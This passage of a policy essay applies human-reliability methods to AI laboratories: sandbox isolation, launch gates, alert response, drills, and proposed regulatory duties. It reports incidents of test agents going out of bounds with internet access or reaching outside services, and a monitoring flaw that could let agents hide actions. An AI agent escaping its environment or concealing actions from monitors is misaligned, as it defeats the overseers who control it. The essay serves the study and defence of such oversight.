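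It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the second wording becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instruction would still apply, so it depends less on the isolation.

### Blocked by default

With a checklist, the engineer has to remember to isolate the test at every launch. If the laboratory blocks access by default, forgetting does no harm. The dangerous error is then opening a connection the test doesn't need, which takes a deliberate request that someone else can refuse. This is why a default block ranks above a checklist in the hierarchy of controls.

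AISI and the large developers have moved in this direction since the summer. AISI used to allow internet access in this kind of test and now requires staff to justify it. OpenAI cuts whole computing clusters off from the internet during training.

Blocks also differ in how easily a person can undo them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale of sandbox strength from 0 to 4. At level 1, the agent can ignore the restriction. At level 2, it can't, but a member of staff can still change the settings. At level 3, someone still has to apply the restriction, but nobody can reverse it afterwards. A laboratory worried about its own engineers' errors should therefore prefer level 3 to level 2, even if the agent could escape from neither.

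The usual objection is that tests need some access. AISI had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The invented laboratory could keep copies of the tools inside the closed network. A download service with an outside connection is a weaker solution. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through an unknown flaw in such a service. OpenAI afterwards kept a few connections for uses such as logging and authentication, and had AI agents attack them. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

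Stronger isolation is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to its research. Under the ALARP test, the invented laboratory might not have to adopt the most expensive measures, but making a setting closed by default should cost very little.

### What each check is worth

Suppose engineers omit the isolation in 1 launch out of 100. HEART's base rate of 0.003 for this kind of task, tripled for time pressure, would give 0.009, which makes the assumed rate plausible but doesn't validate it. With 500 launches a year, the laboratory would start 500 × 0.01 = 5 tests a year with an open connection. The table shows how different checks would change that number.

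| Check before launch | Chance that it misses the omission | Open launches a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Second engineer, highly dependent on the first | 0.505 | 2.5 | 5 months |
| Second engineer, fully independent | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Automatic gate that fails once in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 200 years |

The second engineer's check would be close to independent only if he tested the connection himself without seeing the first engineer's result. If the laboratory needs a second test anyway, it might as well have software run the test.

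The estimate of one open launch every 200 years deserves the same suspicion as the "magic numbers" in old safety reports. It holds only if the gate detects every kind of open connection equally well, but a gate tests only the routes its designers thought of. If 1 omission in 20 opens some other route, the gate misses it, and the laboratory gets 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 open launches a year this way, or one every four years. That is about fifty times the figure in the table. Engineers in a hurry may also bypass the gate. If they do so on 1 launch in 50, whether or not they have set the isolation, they add another 0.1 open launches a year.

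Even with both corrections, the gate is far better than a dependent colleague. But the laboratory would gain more from finding the untested routes and restricting the bypass than from making the gate fail once in 10,000 instead of once in 1,000.

Launching a run with an open connection also doesn't always lead to an attack. AISI's agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs, all of which had internet access, but the cases clustered around one model and one sustained line of activity, so the laboratory can't apply that percentage to a different agent and task. It can still conclude that an open connection may cause harm the first time it occurs.

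### Where the method strains

Critical task analysis assumes that the task stays much the same over time. A plant may keep the same valves for decades, but the invented laboratory gets new models and templates every month. The danger can increase even when no step in the procedure changes. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A chemical company would review its analysis before putting a more reactive liquid in the same tank, and the laboratory should do the same for a more capable model.

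The reviewers' workload can also change even when the model's test scores barely do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. In that comparison, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's to reach 76% reliability. Replacing the second system with the first would give reviewers about a third more work.

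A complicated task can take several days to analyse, so repeating the full analysis every month is unrealistic. The laboratory can instead recheck a short list of assumptions whenever the model, template or contractor changes, and do a new walk-through once or twice a year. It should also record the version, settings and approver of every launch. SC Media recommends such a "receipt" so that if someone discovers a bad configuration months later, the evaluator can tell which tests it affected.

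The lack of error data is fairly easy to fix, because each launch the gate blocks leaves a record of one omission. Five blocked launches in a year would suggest an error rate of 0.01, with a plausible range from about 0.003 to 0.023. The range is still wide, but the data come from the laboratory's own staff and templates. Anthropic found various misconfigurations when it searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests, and a similar search could add errors that the gate missed.

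### Reviewers and fast agents

Unlike a tank operator, who understands what a high level means, an engineer who reviews an agent's work may not understand what the agent was doing and may not have time to find out. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from the attack by OpenAI's agents, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 49 hours to review them. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Such tools should help if reviewers do go back to the transcript.

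Some actions may never reach the reviewer. In a pilot review that began in July, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

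Unlike petrol, an agent with a hard task may also try every way out of its environment, so a gap that could stay harmless in a plant for years might matter within minutes. OpenAI said in August that it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up a concern. Staff then have the 30 minutes already described to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

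Training can't make a person fast enough, so the system has to stop the task before it alerts anyone. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A trip on a tank follows the same order. The person now decides whether to restart the test, which suits someone woken at night better because delay does no harm. They can still dismiss a correct warning and restart a dangerous run, so the laboratory should have a second person examine the evidence separately before any restart.

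### Drills, seeded faults and measured times

The laboratory can't rely on decades of operating experience, but it can create its own evidence by planting faults, such as a template with the isolation missing, and seeing who or what catches them. It should do this inside a second closed environment, so that a planted fault can't cause a real accident.

Software might run about 3,000 of these tests on an automatic gate overnight. If the gate passed them all, that would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, by the standard used earlier for alarm drills, but only for the kinds of fault the laboratory planted. To find other kinds, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet and contact agents they should be isolated from. These attacks are good at revealing unknown routes, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many routes the models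 have missed.

Planted alerts can test the people who watch the runs, much as planted commands tested the recruits in Anthropic's experiment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar, divides error detection into identifying inadequate behaviour and then deciding whether to override the system. The test should score these steps separately, because a responder who doesn't recognise an attack needs a clearer display or better knowledge, while one who recognises it but hesitates to stop an expensive run may need explicit authority to stop it.

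Drills should measure the whole response, from the agent's first forbidden action until the run has stopped and the credentials no longer work. AISI's incident shows why timing should start before the alert. Staff terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July and general security monitoring detected it only on the 28th, so faster responders could have saved at most an hour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed its highest-risk tests.

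*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an OpenAI spokesperson who told Axios that the company also holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through" possible scenarios. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop a run at 3 a.m., but it can't show how long stopping takes or whether the stop button works.

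Evidence about how reliably people respond goes out of date faster in an AI laboratory than in a process plant. With one unannounced drill a fortnight, the laboratory would need just over a year to collect the 29 consecutive successes that support a failure probability below 0.1. By then it might have changed models a dozen times, and the alerts would no longer look like those in the first drills. More frequent drills would take less time overall, but each would be less of a surprise. The laboratory will therefore seldom be able to justify a failure probability below 0.1 for its responders, and sometimes it will not be able to justify even 0.1. Its safety case should depend mainly on the block and the gate, which it can test again after every change.

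## Whether and how AI safety cases should be required to cover human error

The laboratory in that example analyses its launches voluntarily. None of the main rules for frontier AI in Europe or the United States clearly requires a developer to study how its staff could make mistakes, although a determined regulator could interpret some of them as requiring this.

### What the current rules require

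The European code of practice goes into the most detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet the EU AI Act's safety duties. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code as a minimum standard that may influence practice elsewhere. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's safety duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

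The code requires something close to a safety case, though it never uses the term. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must normally give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, known in safety cases as defeaters. If the justification relies on staff who answer alerts, one such condition would be more alerts than they can handle.

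The phrase "human error" doesn't appear in the code either. Its provisions on people cover responsibilities, resources, risk culture and the competence of the teams that test models. Those teams need suitable qualifications, such as three years of relevant work, and enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run its simulations, though the code's figure also includes designing the tests and analysing the results. The security provisions call for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to detect hostile insiders, but an honest engineer who forgets to isolate a test would pass it.

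The code's most useful provision for human error is in its appendix on model evaluations. It requires developers to assess whether their safety mitigations work as planned, in more depth the more the decision to proceed depends on them. The code's examples of mitigations include monitoring a model's outputs. If a person has to act on what the monitor finds, the AI Office could reasonably argue that the assessment must include that person. A developer could reply that an appendix on evaluating models covers only the software. The AI Office could settle this through guidance. The code's drafters have urged it to keep issuing guidance, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

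American state laws are less demanding. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework covers the whole company, so it isn't a safety case for any one system. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

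Illinois adds an annual outside audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety, but need not have worked with human factors experts. The framework has to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which covers a model that evades a reviewer but does not clearly cover a reviewer who approves a harmful change without reading it.

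The Illinois rules on incidents would probably not have covered the intrusions during Irregular's tests either. A reportable incident generally involves death, injury, damage above $1 billion, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and its reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Such a report is more likely to reveal a staff error, although the code's description of the root cause analysis concentrates on the model's outputs.

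California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies designated by the state certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits. The certifying body's standards would then largely determine whether a developer had to examine human error.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary, one-page agreement with six technology companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator must establish whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A monitoring system isn't operating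 as intended if staff dismiss its genuine alerts, so an auditor could decide to test the staff. But the accord doesn't set a common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet to establish standards, and they could define such a test at those meetings.

| Rule | Safety case | Human error | Staff competence | Testing of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
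| EU code of practice | Not by name, but a detailed justification for each model | Not named | Required of evaluation teams | Not named, but mitigations must work as planned |
| California, SB 53 | No, a company-wide framework | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, a similar framework | Same template as California | Same template as California | Same template as California |
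| Illinois, SB 315 | No, a similar framework | Not named in the duties on frameworks, audits and incidents | Required of the outside auditor | Not named, but covers models that evade oversight |
| California, SB 813 (bill) | Left to the certifying body | Left to the certifying body | Left to the certifying body | Left to the certifying body |
| White House accord | No | Not named | Not named | Not named, but auditors check that controls work |

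### The argument for a requirement

The argument for requiring developers to cover human error has four premises. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, and Habli and colleagues at York have each made parts of it.

1. AI safety cases rely on people.
2. That reliance can fail in ways a developer could foresee.
3. Developers have reasons not to look for these failures.
4. Outsiders can't check what nobody has written down.

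The premise about reliance holds for nearly any safety case a developer could write. Even an argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm, no matter who is monitoring it, depends on capability tests that people set up. An engineer who leaves a tool broken in the test environment can make a dangerous model look harmless. To guard against this, Samwald and colleagues' code calls for enough engineering support to find and fix bugs that would lower a model's scores.

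Alarm fatigue, skipped checks and vague handovers were familiar in other industries long before they appeared at AI companies, so a regulator can fairly expect a developer to foresee such errors and look for them. It cannot fairly expect the developer to predict how often its staff will make them, because the best available error rate comes from a mock project, in which Anthropic's recruits approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

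The premise about motives is the weakest of the four. Anthropic ran the permission study itself and published an unflattering result, and also disclosed that its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings. Still, the study supported a product change the company wanted to make, and much of what developers have disclosed followed incidents that were already public.

The Illinois law may also give developers a small reason not to test their human reviewers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose two companies each tell the public that their reviewers provide strong oversight. One has never tested its reviewers, and the other has found that its reviewers miss half of the harmful changes. The first company can more easily plead good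 faith, an advantage that a duty to test would remove.

The premise about written claims has good support from chemical safety, where HSE's reviewers could challenge implausible error rates because companies had written them down. DeepMind's case gave its reviewers no comparable figures to test. Assessors who work inside a company can watch staff directly, but they still need a stated claim to compare with what they see.

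Safety documents are not always public. Illinois lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from published audits, and it exempts their assessments of internal-use risks from public records requests. The federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, has urged the president to release it.

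Together the premises show that voluntary practice will probably leave a gap, but not that a legal duty would close it. Nobody has demonstrated that America's human factors duty reduced chemical accidents. The argument is therefore stronger for a specific duty that is cheap to comply with than for an elaborate one.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI, which treats full safety cases as an aspiration, could object that the methods are immature. Human reliability research partly supports this objection, since Liao and colleagues found that analysts using the same method could produce estimates that differed by a factor of ten. This is a good reason not to demand error probabilities from AI developers, and British inspectors don't demand them from chemical sites either. A developer can still plant 50 known faults in a review queue and count how many its staff catch, without settling disputes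 about methods such as HEART or THERP.

Another worry is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. The report behind OSHA's 1992 rule criticized detailed specifications on similar grounds, and the European code's drafters share the concern. The code therefore requires a developer to revise its justification when a change in the model's abilities or use materially undermines it, and usually to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. A duty to cover human error could use the same triggers. It should also add a cut in the number of overseers and a jump in the number of alerts, since the code's examples include neither.

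Haddon-Cave and Leveson both warned that safety cases can become paperwork that confirms what the company already believes. A section on human error could easily become this too, with a paragraph on training copied from one model's report to the next. HSE guards against this with walk-throughs on site. Nothing in the European code or the Illinois audit provisions requires anyone to watch staff at work, so this is a strong objection to adding a human-error duty to either without such a check.

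Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. A safety case that names a reviewer as a safeguard could create one. After an incident, the company would blame the reviewer who clicked "approve" rather than the workload of 300 other requests in the queue that day. Uber's driver was blamed in much this way after the Tempe crash. A rule could reduce this danger by requiring developers to report working conditions and to give test results for teams instead of individuals. It could also forbid them from disciplining anyone for missing a planted fault.

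Developers seldom say openly that work on human error would take effort away from the model's own risks, but their priorities suggest they believe it. None of the four claims that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI concerns how staff respond to a detection. The analysis needn't take much time. If a team of four spends three days on each of ten critical tasks, the total is 120 person-days, or about half of one person's working year. The Illinois framework and audit duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford that. The time of people who understand the models is scarcer, so a human factors specialist should lead the work and consult them only when a task requires it.

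The most serious objection is that developers should automate oversight instead of studying the people who do it badly. Anthropic's permission study gives this some support, since the classifier did far better than the recruits. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that people often can't perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms require of them. If so, a rule that refines human oversight could make a bad safeguard seem adequate.

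But automation shifts people's work to other tasks. Someone still has to choose the classifier's threshold, decide which systems it covers, restart jobs it blocks and check that it is running. Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, were not running on contractors' chats. An analysis of human error would also often favour automation. A developer that finds its reviewers catch only one dangerous command in seven has a strong reason to install an automatic block. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring every safeguard to include a person, but not against requiring developers to find out how well the people they rely on perform.

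### Four ways to write the duty

The chemical, nuclear and medical device rules suggest four designs. The costs in the table are rough judgements because no developer has published figures for such work.

| Design | What the developer submits | Who could judge it | Likely cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare duty to consider human factors | A short passage in its framework or model report | Anyone can see whether the passage exists, but hardly anyone can judge whether it is adequate | A few days of work | Write that trained staff review all alerts |
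| Mandatory written programme | A list of critical tasks, with analyses, staffing, workload and reviews of changes | An auditor with a checklist and some human factors knowledge | One or two full-time staff, plus the audit | Complete every form without changing the work |
| Goal-setting duty | An argument, with evidence, that its reliance on people is justified | A regulator's specialists in human factors and AI | Several months of work for each major case, plus the regulator's staff | Choose favourable assumptions and show the examiners the best team |
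| Validation tests with real overseers | A test plan fixed in advance, and every result | An independent evaluator with access to the live system | Modest staff time, but a lot of preparation | Plant easy faults, warn the staff or report only the best test |

**A bare duty** to address human error would be the easiest to adopt. Illinois could add "human error in oversight and testing" to the ten topics that developers' frameworks must already cover. A regulator could then cite the duty against a developer that had ignored the subject completely, but OSHA's experience suggests it would achieve little more.

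**A written programme**, like the one Contra Costa County requires of refineries, fits the Illinois audit better. The auditor could check whether the developer had analysed how reviewers handle alerts, assessed night shifts and reviewed the last cut in staff. Qualified auditors may be hard to find. The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* already raises that question about the existing audit, which combines auditing standards with expertise in frontier models. Human factors specialists from aviation or nuclear power could join the audit team, though they would have to learn what the staff are overseeing. The bigger problem is that a developer could run an exemplary programme while its reviewers still missed most harmful changes.

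**A goal-setting duty** lets a developer choose its methods but requires it to persuade a specialist that they work, as British chemical and offshore companies must. It copes best with new technology because it doesn't prescribe particular controls, but it also needs the most capable regulator. The European code was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5–15 companies. If each of 15 companies submitted a report every six months, and each report took four person-months to examine, as DeepMind's case did, the regulator would need 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 person-months a year, or about ten full-time examiners. With five companies it would need three or four. The EU could afford either number, but it would not be sensible for each of the fifty American states to hire its own team. Examiners would also need the right to visit, because a developer could otherwise report that its night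 shift works the same way as its day shift when it doesn't.

**Validation tests** produce the evidence that every other design lacks. Suppose a developer claims that its responders catch at least 80% of genuine alerts. An evaluator plants 50 alerts over several weeks, and the responders catch 40. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, so the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. The responders would spend only 25 hours on the test even if each alert took the full half hour that OpenAI allows, but designing 50 realistic attacks would take much longer.

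If a test has a pass mark, developers have an incentive to repeat it until they pass. Responders who catch only 70% of alerts have about an 8% chance of passing a test that requires them to catch at least 40 out of 50. A developer that secretly ran five such tests would have a 34% chance of at least one pass to submit. The rule should therefore require developers to register every test beforehand and have an outsider choose the faults and their timing.

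Tests also work only for tasks that people repeat. Nobody can plant 50 flawed safety cases to see whether OpenAI's senior leaders would veto them, and the leaders would recognize the test by the second attempt. For rare decisions, a specialist has to examine what information the leaders receive, who is free to disagree, and what happened the last time someone did.

For these reasons, tests seem best as one part of a goal-setting duty. The developer would identify the few repeated human tasks on which its safety case depends, test those, and argue for the rest. The AI Office could ask for much of this under the existing European code if it decided that "mitigations" include the people who operate them. American states have no such specialist examiners, so they could probably enforce no more than a written programme with a few compulsory tests.

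### Developer, deployer or evaluator

A company can only prevent errors if it controls the conditions that cause them. Most of the duty therefore falls on the developer, which hires its internal reviewers and responders, sets their workload and decides which models to run. It also designs the permission requests and default settings that its customers use.

When a bank deploys a coding agent with access to its payment system, the bank rather than the developer decides which accounts the agent can reach and who reviews its changes. The British government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells both developers and "system operators", its term for organisations that deploy AI, to grant a system only the permissions it needs. The state frontier laws place their main duties on developers, so the bank's duties would have to come mainly from other rules.

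Neither the developer nor the bank should be able to rely on the other's staff to cover a gap in its own analysis. If the developer's safety case counts the bank's reviewer as a safeguard, the developer should have to show that typical reviewers catch errors with the screen it supplies, much as a pump maker tests its design with nurses. The bank should then have to show that its reviewers work under conditions similar to those in the test, because a test with rested reviewers who see ten changes a day wouldn't support a claim about tired reviewers who see 200.

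The largest gap in the current rules is their coverage of outside evaluators. Irregular supplied the faulty test environments to three developers, yet the Illinois duties on frameworks, audits and incidents apply only to developers. Under the Illinois law, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation also doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. The European code requires outside evaluators to have expertise and protect information, but its qualification criteria don't include showing that a test environment is closed. It also lets a developer rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. The British code is stricter here because it calls for due diligence on outside providers.

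The developer and the evaluator should both have a duty. If only the evaluator had one, developers might stop checking, and if only developers had one, three of them might each inspect the same environment or each assume that the evaluator had done so. The developer's and evaluator's tasks should differ, because two companies that sign the same checklist are likely to miss the same fault. The evaluator could configure the environment and record who approved each outside connection. The developer could then run its own automatic test from inside the environment before loading the model, so that its check doesn't depend on what the evaluator believed.

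Many evaluators are small, and the paperwork from a heavy duty could drive some out. Developers would then depend even more on the few that remained, and a single setup error could affect the whole industry. Limiting evaluators' duties to configuration, records and prompt reporting of errors would reduce that risk, and developers have more money to pay for the tests.
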